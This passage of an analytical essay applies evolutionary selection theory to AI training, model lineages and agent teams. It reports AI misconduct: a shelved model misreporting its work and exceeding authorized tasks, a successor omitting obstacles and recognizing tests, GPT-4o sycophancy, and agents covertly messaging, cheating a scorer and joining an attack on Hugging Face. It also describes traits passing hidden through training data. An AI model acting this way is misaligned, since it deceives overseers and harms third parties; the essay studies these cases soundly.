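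*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring right answers +1 and wrong answers −1 regardless of how the rest of the group did, so that even a unanimous group produces an update. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, each becomes less likely, which leaves more probability for a right one. The missing signal in unanimous groups therefore comes from comparing answers only with their own group.

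Changing the scoring can't help, however, if a designer who dislikes the rivalry gives every answer a reward of 1, right or wrong. GRPO then produces no update. Fixed scores produce an update for each group, but it only makes whatever the model happened to write more likely, and these updates cancel over many groups. Either way, the model learns nothing about which answers are right.

### What a shared reward does

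In Frank's equation, evening out the members' shares leaves selection among groups in place, but training has no selection among groups unless the designer builds it in.

One way to do this is to give every answer its group's average reward. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, all four answers get 0.5. GRPO compares these equal rewards only with each other, so it makes no update. If the designer instead compares each group's reward with the model's usual average reward on the prompt, say 0.3, all four answers become more likely, even the two wrong ones. But right answers appear more often in successful groups, so over many groups the model still learns to give them more often.

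Rewarding each answer with the group's average weakens the training signal. In a group of four, a right answer raises the average by a quarter, so the average update is a quarter as strong as it would be with individual rewards, and chance differences in the other answers add noise. The quarter is also the relatedness, 1/n, of four unrelated members, because the answers are independent and each one moves the group's average only through its own share. For ordinary questions the designer gains nothing from group rewards, because the answers couldn't harm each other to begin with.

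The comparison with biology becomes more useful when answers do affect each other's rewards. Developers who want varied answers often add a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO then trains for. In a group of K answers, the average update follows

own reward − (effect on the other answers' rewards)/(K − 1)

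The designer usually wants the highest total reward for the group, which would mean adding each answer's effect on the others at full weight. GRPO instead subtracts part of that effect, so it favors answers that lower the rewards of the rest. Gao and colleagues compare this to natural selection in small populations, where a type can spread by harming others, which biologists call spite. The formula resembles the usual rule for kin selection, in which an act spreads if its effect on the actor plus relatedness times its effect on others is positive, but GRPO has a negative number in place of relatedness.

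Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and the reward is the quality multiplied by 3 if the answers differ and by 1 if they match. Two different answers each get a reward of 2.4, and two identical answers each get 0.8. The rewards within each pair are equal, so GRPO makes no update and can't learn to favor variety. A bonus that depends on pairs of answers keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight, and less than half in groups of any size.

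Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, rewarding a nine-billion-parameter model for reproducing the spread of opinion among the people surveyed. With two answers per question, the model trained with GRPO collapsed onto the majority opinion, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward, multiplied by K. This lowered the error to 0.08.

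Team-GRPO has the same effect as repression of competition in biology, since an answer's reward can rise only if the group's total rises. But the designer produces this effect by changing a formula, which takes no reward from any answer.

Even in the tournament, the winning answer has no offspring. The training program uses it to adjust the weights, which produced the losing answers too, and the model writes the next round's answers from the adjusted weights. Training on a successful answer can also change behavior on unrelated prompts, as training on label A did on label B. A successful animal may displace a rival's offspring from the next generation, but it doesn't change the rival's genes.

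### Methods that keep several models

Some training methods do keep a population of competing models. In 2017, DeepMind researchers introduced population-based training, which trains many networks side by side with different settings, such as the size of each training step. From time to time, it replaces a weak network with a copy of a strong one and slightly changes the copy's settings. Ordinary training improves each network between these rounds, and the copies inherit the improvements.

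This is differential replication, with the breeder choosing which networks to copy. As with any breeding by individual scores, a network that took points from its teammates would spread.

*Evolution strategies* use a population differently. A program scores many small variations on one set of weights, moves the weights toward the variations that scored best, and discards the variations. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats these methods as closely related to natural selection, since both rely on the covariance between performance and the values of the weights. But the next round's variations all come from the single updated set of weights, so the best variations don't start lineages of their own.

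Frank also separates methods whose copies inherit what a network has learned from methods whose copies inherit only its starting point. His example of the second kind is a simplified version of an experiment by Hinton and Nowlan. Each member of a population was a string of 20 zeros and ones, and only one string counted as a success, so a random string had about a one in a million chance of matching it. Hinton and Nowlan let each string try random changes during its life. A string that reached the target left more copies, but of its original form. Strings that began closer to the target succeeded more often, so selection could improve the population step by step. With this kind of inheritance, a network's copies don't inherit a trick it learned during training, whereas in population-based training they would.

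Evolutionary model merging applies selection to combinations of models that have already been trained. Sakana AI published a version in 2024. Each member of the population is a recipe for combining the weights of existing models, and its fitness is the combined model's score on a chosen test. The parent models do not compete with each other, and one model can contribute to many recipes.

### Archives of self-modifying agents

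The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), with its archive of coding agents, comes closer to a population with lineages. The agents' underlying language model stays fixed while the program around it evolves. That program determines how an agent searches through files, runs tests or checks its work. The later Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) explicitly treats an agent's code as its genotype and the record of its attempts at a task, including whether they succeeded, as its phenotype. An agent's fitness is the share of tasks it can be expected to solve.

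*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes one round of HyperAgents, a related system in which each agent has one part that solves tasks and another that can rewrite both parts. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive. The parent's rewriting part reads the code and scores of earlier agents, then proposes a change. The program applies the change to a copy of the parent, scores the copy on a fixed set of tasks, and adds it to the archive. Earlier agents stay in the archive and can become parents later.

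Agents are never removed from such an archive, so they compete only to be parents and for testing time. HGM, another successor, creates a new agent when the number of task attempts so far, raised to a fixed power, is at least the number of agents in the archive. Otherwise, it tests an existing agent. If the power were one half, 100 attempts would allow new agents until the archive held more than ten.

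Repression could have an effect here because agents leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose an archive has three agents that solve 20, 40 and 60 percent of the tasks, and the rule picks parents in proportion to their scores. Of 12 new agents, two would descend from the first, four from the second and six from the third. If the children scored exactly as their parents did, they would average 47 percent, compared with 40 percent for the parents. If rewriting also added five points on average, the children would reach 52 percent. A rule that gave every agent four children would remove the seven points due to selection and keep the five due to rewriting.

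But the agents would not become more cooperative, because each one works alone for its own score and has no shared output to help or damage. Giving them equal numbers of offspring would only slow the developer's search.

Newer systems also weaken the link between parents and offspring. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) argues that most existing methods propose changes based on the record of the chosen parent or a small group of parents. Its method compares successes and failures across the whole population to decide how to change the selected parent, so a child can benefit from an agent it does not descend from. In Price's equation this is part of transmission, and it makes each lineage's own success matter less, as borrowing between companies does in Boudry and Friederich's account.

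The newest example is harder to reconcile with the view that people do all the selecting. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls methods "evaluate-and-select" if they use results on later tasks to decide which agents, groups or lineages to keep or expand. It asks whether coding agents could decide for themselves which changes to carry forward, without those results. Boudry called the Darwin Gödel Machine a case of breeding because people wrote the tests. That argument would no longer be enough if agents chose without the tests. Developers would still set up the system and could stop it, but the agents would do part of the selecting, and any bias they had toward versions like themselves would affect what survived.

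### Whether gradient descent counts as selection

Developers train most large models individually by gradient descent rather than by any of these population methods. Gradient descent makes small, repeated adjustments to a model's weights to reduce error, and some researchers think this is itself a kind of selection.

*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes a way to see training as selection. A large network starts with random weights, which contain a great variety of patterns. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others, much as a developing brain prunes its least-used synapses (connections between nerve cells). But this selection happens only once, because nothing creates new variation on top of what the network has learned, and pushing it in a new direction affects the entire network and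 damages existing knowledge. The comparison to pruning is helpful, but neither patterns nor synapses copy themselves, so by Lewontin's conditions a pattern that grows stronger has survived without reproducing.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) challenges a different use of the comparison. Some people expect AI abilities to leap ahead of developers' control, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had selected for. Pope thinks human abilities leapt because culture began to save what people learned. When an animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost, and only its genes pass on. At two brain updates a second, a person would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. If culture saved only one ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

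AI developers don't throw learning away like this. They put most of their computing power into one big model, because spreading it over millions of small, slightly different ones would give worse results. Pope's argument is strong against predictions that rely on the human leap, but it doesn't settle whether reinforcing one behavior over another counts as selection. It does give a reason to expect little selection among whole training runs, since there are few to choose from. Archives of agents differ from both of Pope's cases because they have an outer loop that selects among many variants, but each child keeps the changes its parent made, so the learning isn't lost.

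Frank makes the strongest case for a common structure. He starts from Price's equation and shows that one formula covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for the values that change, such as an animal's traits or a network's weights. The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to those values. M, the metric, determines how far a given force moves them. The bias, b, covers other directed changes, such as the momentum that many training programs add by continuing in the direction of recent steps, and ξ is random noise.

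In a population, M is the variance of the trait (with several traits, a table of their variances and covariances), and f is the slope of relative fitness on the trait. If a trait has a variance of 0.04 and relative fitness rises by 0.5 per unit of the trait, selection raises the average trait by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. In gradient descent, M is the step size the developer chose. With a step size of 0.04 and a slope of 0.5, a weight also rises by 0.02.

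Frank calls the formula a "notational partition" of change, not a discovery that training is Darwinian. He says that methods with a single set of weights follow it without tracking any variants. He derives their case by letting the differences in a population shrink toward zero. The slope of fitness across its members then becomes the gradient at one point, so selection and gradient-based training can give the same numbers even though the processes differ.

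Selection and gradient descent no longer produce the same change when the members of a population are identical. The variance is then zero, so selection cannot change the trait, however strongly the trait affects fitness. Selection also tends to use up the variance it depends on, which mutation must then restore. Gradient descent changes a single set of weights by the same amount whether or not any other set exists.

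## Whether selection acts among commercial and open models

Gradient descent changes one set of weights at a time, but many sets exist at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other firms sell their own models, and on open platforms anyone can download a model, change it and publish the result. Whether these models form a Darwinian population depends on how they vary, what they inherit and how successfully they leave descendants.

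### How new versions arise

Commercial firms release few models but try many variants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Staff often test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one candidate update. Customers see only the result, so most of the variation exists briefly inside the company.

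Open models are far more numerous. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Many of these descend from another model on the site, as fine-tunes, adapters, merges or quantizations. A quantization stores the same weights with fewer digits so the model can run on cheaper machines.

Developers choose most of these changes for a purpose, as Boudry and Friederich pointed out, but that doesn't prevent selection.

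### What a new model inherits

Fine-tuning is the closest thing to ordinary inheritance. The new model starts from its parent's weights and keeps most of what the parent learned through a short course of further training. Merging gives a model several parents. The simplest method averages their weights, so a weight of 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the merged model. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction and find it much rarer than the other methods.

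Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. The probabilities carry more information. If the teacher gives "cat" 70 percent and "dog" 20 percent, a student that sees only the chosen word doesn't see that "dog" was also likely. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, so traits can pass between models whose weights have no common origin.

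Firms also reuse data and code. OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models, so an older model can influence a newer one that inherits none of its weights. Reusing a reward program has a similar effect, because it pushes each new model toward the behavior the program scores highly.

Distillation can also carry traits between rival firms, since a competitor can collect a model's answers through its public service and train on them. In the safety report on its latest models, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation. If such protections work, a model's traits stay mostly within its own firm's models, and differences between firms last longer.

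### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a student on these answers without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named cats much more than before.

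Cloud and colleagues explained this by the two models' shared starting weights. Suppose one weight affects both which numbers a model writes and which animals it prefers. If the teacher prefers cats because that weight is higher, its numbers will also change slightly. A student with the same starting weights can learn to produce those numbers by raising the same weight, which also changes its preference among animals. In a model that started from different random weights, numbers and animals may have no such connection. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, so a shared base seemed necessary.

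Later work has softened this limit. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) used families of small open models whose developers had deliberately varied the starting weights and the order of the training data. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

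| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size of model | 18% | 1.9 |
| Model family | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but most of it depends on one. The medians leave out students that did no better than the controls, so the typical effect between unrelated models was even smaller. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why a shared base matters. An instruction such as "love cats" pushes a model's internal activity in a particular direction, and part of that direction is specific to the model.

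The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training and 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent for the original model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small adapter, so they call it an artifact of the method. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with all the weights in training when researchers implant the teacher's trait by steering its internal activity, and Tang and colleagues found some transfer in a small model without steering. How often the effect occurs in commercial training remains unclear.

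Traits can pass through ordinary prose as well. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on a teacher model's paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to it and by 18.1 when they contradicted it. Removing suspicious content from training data would not stop this, though a record of which model wrote the data might help. These tests used the same model as teacher and student. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which plain, concise answers passed biases between different model families, and none of the researchers' defenses could reliably detect them.

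Students do not always copy their teachers' traits accurately. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined preferences for 30 colors and found that a student sometimes acquired a preference for a similar color more strongly than the teacher's own preference. For example, a teacher that preferred navy might produce a student that preferred blue. In Price's equation, this difference between teacher and student is part of the transmission term.

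Heredity thus exists among models, but it is uneven. A model may still have influence after it is withdrawn, because a developer may already have used its answers to train another model.

### Family trees among open models

The distillation experiments measure behavior, but in pairs of models in the laboratory. Laufer and colleagues studied a real population of models and could trace which descended from which. In one example, a language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. Only two of these children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

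One study treated the information Hugging Face stores about each model, such as its license, languages and task, as the model's DNA. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as expected if traits are inherited. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

Random mutation would make siblings less like each other than like their parent. If each child changed a random 10 percent of its parent's traits, it would match its parent on 90 percent of them, but two siblings would match on only a little over 80 percent. Siblings are more alike when developers all make the same changes. If every developer changed the same 10 percent in the same way, siblings would match completely, and each would differ from the parent on that 10 percent.

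The traits also changed quickly. The license differed between parent and child in 15 percent of about 320,000 cases, and the task differed in 23 percent. Most license changes went from commercial or restrictive terms, such as those on Google's Gemma models, toward permissive ones, and some may have violated the parent's license. Derived models also listed fewer languages and moved toward English only. Their documentation was on average about half as long as the parent's, and about 30 percent of them had documentation with automatically generated text.

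Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and the habits of open-source developers drive these changes. Those forces could do so without selection among models. Suppose half the models have restrictive licenses and half have permissive ones, and every model has the same number of children. If 20 percent of the children of restrictive models become permissive and 4 percent of the children of permissive models become restrictive, the permissive share rises from 50 to 58 percent in one generation, entirely through transmission. To find selection, researchers would have to compare the average number of children that models with each license had.

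The data have a more basic limit for studying cooperation or deception, because license and language labels reveal little about a model's behavior. A model whose developer lists only English may still answer in Spanish. The labels also can't show whether a tendency to take credit for others' work runs in model families. Researchers could find out by running the same behavioral test on several generations of a family, since the weights are public.

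### Sales, use and descendants

Fitness in the repression models means number of descendants, so an AI model that sells well or has many users isn't necessarily fit. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was an image classifier from Falconsai that detects explicit pictures, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs. Quantizations make a model easier to use, but they and adapters are much less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants of their own. They are a little like an animal's muscle cells, which help the animal function but don't contribute to the next generation.

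Sales help a commercial firm pay for its next training run, and feedback from use can shape that run. But the firm can build its next model on any weights it chooses, including those of a model it never sold.

GPT-6.1 Astra may be such a case. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but dropped the plan in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. One improvement, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, was that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make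 a system push through obstacles and still respect its limits.

Digital Trends also reported that OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape future versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore had no customers, but later models may descend from its underlying weights. When a developer withholds a model because of an unwanted trait but keeps building on it, this selects against the trait in the models customers use, and much less in the models the developer builds from.

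About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not trace its weights, so it may descend from the shelved model, but this is unproven. The safety report that thezvi quotes states that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles the reporting problem in GPT-6.1. The newer models could have inherited it, or OpenAI's training could have produced it again, since similar rewards tend to have similar effects. Either way, withholding a product did not keep a related fault out of the models that followed.

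### User approval as a selection criterion

OpenAI had withdrawn a model before, but only after releasing it. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

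User approval had influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thinks this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. After training, it gave the new model to a small number of users, whose reactions compared well with those of users who still had the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and it relied on the users' reactions.

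An added reward can reverse a choice. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if approval makes up 40 percent of the total, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total.

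Only the comparison between the old and new versions was selection among models, since the reward acted within training, as transmission. Both steps pushed in the same direction because they relied on the same judges, and testing a model with users does little to guard against a fault that users like.

The case also supports the view that firms act as breeders. OpenAI noticed the trait, removed the version within days and committed to blocking future launches over behavior problems, even when the measurements looked good. Selection for flattery lasted only until OpenAI recognized it, but a milder form that pleased users without attracting public attention would have been easier to miss. OpenAI had already released several updates aimed at personality.

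### Few firms and few generations

A skeptic could accept these examples and still doubt that selection explains much. Only a handful of firms build the most capable models, and each releases a few versions a year and deliberately redesigns its models between releases. As a rule of thumb in biology, selection outweighs chance only if a trait's advantage exceeds roughly one divided by the population size. With five competing lines, an advantage of less than about 20 percent per generation would be hard to tell from luck. A bad investment or the loss of a research team could matter more than any trait of the models.

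The objection is much weaker for open models because there are so many of them. But most have no descendants, and developers often pick a base model for its size, license or maker's reputation. These are heritable to some degree but have little to do with whether a model competes with its neighbors.

Defenders of the selection argument can reply that competition filters what firms choose even if no firm ever fails. This part of Hendrycks's market argument needs the fewest assumptions. Bloomberg's report on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra described a heated battle for business customers between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were to begin trading days later. OpenAI claimed that its model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. A firm in that position has strong reasons to favor whatever raises such scores, including persistence, which in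 GPT-6.1 came with disregard for limits.

Buyers don't always reward caution, although Boudry and Friederich expect them to favor safe AI. Boudry notes that some users complained when chatbots became so careful that they were boring, and that people mocked Google when its image generator produced ethnically diverse Vikings. Customers may thus push against safety measures they find annoying as well as behavior they find dangerous.

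Both sides can be right that competitive pressure exists and still disagree about how it works. Suppose five firms test each new model for 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 weeks, an average of 5. If competition drives the firm that tests longest out of business, the average falls to 4.25. If all five firms survive but each cuts its testing by a week, the average falls to 4. The first change is selection among firms, while the second, larger change comes entirely from their decisions. Competition can therefore reduce testing across an industry without any line of models dying out, and a researcher who looked only for differential replication would miss that reduction.

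The Astra episode is weak evidence against the strongest version of this worry. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in the middle of the contest, but the delay was short and the successor had a reporting fault of its own. The tests may also become less reliable as filters. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being able to recognize a test than GPT-6 Astra did.

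The evidence suggests that selection acts among commercial models, but is probably weak compared with deliberate redesign. Conditions for selection are better among open models, but nobody has yet measured whether a model's behavioral traits affect how many descendants it has.

### Who the members and the equalizer would be

To apply the repression models to open models, one would treat the models derived from a common base as members of a group. They compete for the attention of developers who might build on them, though not for weights, which anyone can copy. The platform would be the equalizer. Hugging Face already ranks models by a trending score, and it could instead show derived models equally often. That would prevent a developer from gaining descendants through an exaggerated description, but it would also hide the better models. Checking the descriptions would prevent the unfair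 gain while preserving useful competition.

In the commercial market, the members would be the firms, each with its line of models. A firm can gain at the others' expense by releasing a model before testing it properly, distilling a rival's model without permission, or keeping users through flattery. If an accident then turns the public against AI, every firm loses. Giving all firms equal market shares would remove these temptations but also most of the reward for making a good product, so a narrower form of repression makes more sense. If every firm had to complete the same tests before release, none could get ahead by skipping them, and a better model would still win customers.

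A government could impose such a rule, or the firms could enforce it on each other, which would be policing. Rai notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for slower AI development in September 2026. A firm that slowed down alone would only restrain itself, like a member with low competitiveness in Frank's equation. Policing would require the firms to spend something on holding each other back, for example by paying inspectors who could delay any firm's release.

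Even full repression of competition among firms would act on their sales, and a model can have descendants without being sold. A rule about releases would have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, as OpenAI's own decision did, but OpenAI could still have trained its next model from the same weights or on Astra's answers. To affect the traits that models inherit, the rule would also have to cover which weights and data a firm may build on.

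## Whether a group of AI agents has a fitness

Firms and families of models last for years, but a team of AI agents may last only an hour. For example, an operator might assemble ten agents to repair a program, collect the result and shut them down. Frank's equation multiplies each member's number of descendants by the success of its group, and policing cannot spread without that factor. It isn't obvious what group success could be for a team that will soon disappear.

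### Offspring members and offspring groups

Biologists measure a group's fitness either as the average number of offspring its members leave or as the number of new groups it founds. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler separated the two measures in 1988, and the philosopher Samir Okasha made the distinction central to his 2006 book on levels of selection. Suppose the ten deer in a herd raise 30 fawns, which all join other herds. The herd's fitness is 3 counting fawns per deer and zero counting new herds.

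*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) models particles, which could be cells, living in separate patches of food. Whenever a particle uses a unit of food, it either divides or leaves to found a group in an empty patch. When a patch runs out of food, every particle still in it dies. If the particles always divide, a single founder in a patch with 100 units of food grows into a group of 101, and all of them die without founding a new group. Doulcier and colleagues count the founders a group sends out in its lifetime, and in their model a population of groups survives only if the expected number is above one. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's web page *Ecological scaffolding* likewise describes a group that can grow but not reproduce as an evolutionary dead end, like the body cells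 that die with an animal.

Frank's equation measures a group's fitness by counting offspring members. Okasha suggested that this measure fits the early stages in the evolution of a new kind of individual, such as when single cells first live together, and that counting offspring groups becomes better once the groups reproduce as units. According to *Scaffolding individuality*, the traditional view is that temporary groups don't last long enough to be reproducing units. Most teams of agents look like temporary groups, so on that view only their offspring members could be counted.

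### Selection among groups and within them

The two-level version of Price's equation shows how group fitness and repression of competition fit together. If groups are the same size and offspring inherit their parents' trait exactly,

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E(Cov_g(w, z))/w̄

W is the average number of offspring per group member, and Z is the group's average trait. Cov(W, Z) therefore measures selection among groups. Cov_g(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and trait among the members of one group. E averages this covariance over all groups, so this term measures selection within groups.

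Suppose there are two groups of ten, and some members help their group (z = 1) while the others do not (z = 0).

| Group | Helpers | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly helpers | 8 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Mostly non-helpers | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Helpers do worse than non-helpers in both groups, so their share falls from 80 to 75 percent in one and from 20 percent to zero in the other. But 12 of the 20 offspring are helpers, so their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 60 percent. Selection among groups adds 18 percentage points, and selection within groups subtracts 8.

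Suppose an equalizer gives every member its group's average, so that everyone in the mostly helping group leaves 1.6 offspring and everyone in the other leaves 0.4. Fitness no longer varies within either group, so the within-group term is zero. The helpers' share rises by 0.18 to 0.68, entirely because of the difference between groups. This is full policing in Frank's equation, ignoring the fitness lost to policing.

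If the equalizer also made both groups leave the same number of offspring, the helpers' share would stay at 50 percent. Equal shares help cooperation evolve only if groups still differ in success. A designer who equalizes shares within teams and also treats every team alike therefore stops selection.

If one counts offspring groups instead, each group is a single unit with one trait and one number of successors, and the equation describes only selection among groups.

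### What a team can leave behind

Once an operator shuts a team down, its agents have no offspring and the team founds no other team, whether it did excellent work or failed. Average fitness is therefore zero, and Price's equation is undefined because it divides by average fitness.

A team of agents has a fitness only if something about it passes to later agents, and passes to more of them when the team does well. Starting another team is not enough. If the operator launches the same team every morning regardless of how the previous day went, every team has one successor, so the covariance between success and number of successors is zero.

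Teams that run on the same model can pass on only text. The text could be a single agent's memory file or the whole team's configuration: its roles, instructions, tools and files, and the rules for who hands work to whom.

An operator might find that one agent in a team of ten is an excellent reviewer, copy its file into 50 agents on other teams, and discard everything else. The team's members then average five offspring each, but the team has no offspring teams. If the operator instead uses the team's whole configuration to set up five new teams, the members again average five offspring each, and the team has five offspring teams.

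When operators copy single files, an agent can gain by taking credit for its teammates' work. If they copy whole configurations instead, every member's file gets the same number of copies, so the within-group term is zero without any policing. This is similar to a poultry breeder selecting whole cages of hens.

### Score, revenue and reuse

Operators already measure how well their teams do, but those measures may differ from a team's fitness. In a hypothetical case, Team A completes 90 percent of its tasks correctly, costs $10 per task, and has its configuration used as the basis for 1,000 later teams. Team B completes 95 percent correctly, costs $40 per task, and is the basis for 300. Customers pay $50 for each correct result.

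| Measure | Team A | Team B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 90% | 95% | B |
| Average revenue per task | $45 | $47.50 | B |
| Average profit per task | $35 | $7.50 | A |
| Later teams with its configuration | 1,000 | 300 | A |

The ranking by profit also depends on the price customers pay for a correct result. Above $600, B would be the more profitable team because its extra accuracy would earn more than it cost.

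Only the reuse of a team's configuration resembles reproduction. A task score is more like a deer's running speed, which may raise fitness but isn't fitness. A team's revenue could pay for more copies of it, but the operator could spend the money on copies of another team. If 650 teams had used each configuration before, A's fitness would be 1,000/650, or about 1.5, and B's would be about 0.5. A's share of the teams would rise from 50 to 77 percent.

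Reuse isn't always evidence that a configuration works well. A may have 1,000 successors only because it is the default in the software that operators use. And if configurations never change, selection can make the better one more common but can't produce one better than those the operator began with.

### Cooperation without descendants

Agents can cooperate even when nobody will copy them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation on tens of thousands of agents, most of which it meant to keep apart from each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face.

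Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and most of their joint work went into making the automatic scorer accept their results anyway. The attack grew out of a search for information about that scorer. The agents divided up the work, took assignments from a few coordinators and posted what they found. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, where an agent concentrates on its own task and leaves the general research to others.

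None of this gave the agents any descendants. OpenAI's staff decided how many agents to start, and they did not start more because agents helped the group. Helping didn't raise scores either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept working to get past a further check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make. OpenAI later quarantined the main model's weights, so the episode probably reduced the model's chance of having successors.

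Relatedness does not explain the cooperation. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest came from a single internal model, so nearly all the agents involved had identical weights, and Frank's relatedness coefficient, r, is undefined.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began in training. It trains some agents to delegate work and talk to each other on a shared task, and it believes this behavior carried over to agents that had no permission to communicate. Its monitors found such communication becoming more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. If OpenAI is right, earlier rewards for teamwork changed the weights, and those weights led the agents to cooperate in July. Group success would then have mattered during training, although no team reproduced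 there either.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because the rate of communication could have risen for other reasons. Agents often began by leaving notes for themselves, so training may have rewarded note-taking rather than teamwork. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how training produced the behavior.

Some agents that appeared to make sacrifices also had little to lose. Coordinators looked for agents that were about to run out of time, or that expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did. One agent that expected disqualification wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents with more to lose were sometimes less willing to make sacrifices. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments canceled its own because it judged the risk to its task too great for a small benefit.

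Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 21 as interested in helping other agents. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail. They studied only agents that had used the message system, so their findings may not hold for the many others in the evaluation.

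The incident is a good reason not to infer a group fitness from good teamwork. It does not refute Frank's theory, which describes one way that cooperation can evolve and allows for others. It was also a weak test of repression of competition, because the agents had little to compete for. Each had its own task, and one agent's success did not reduce another's.

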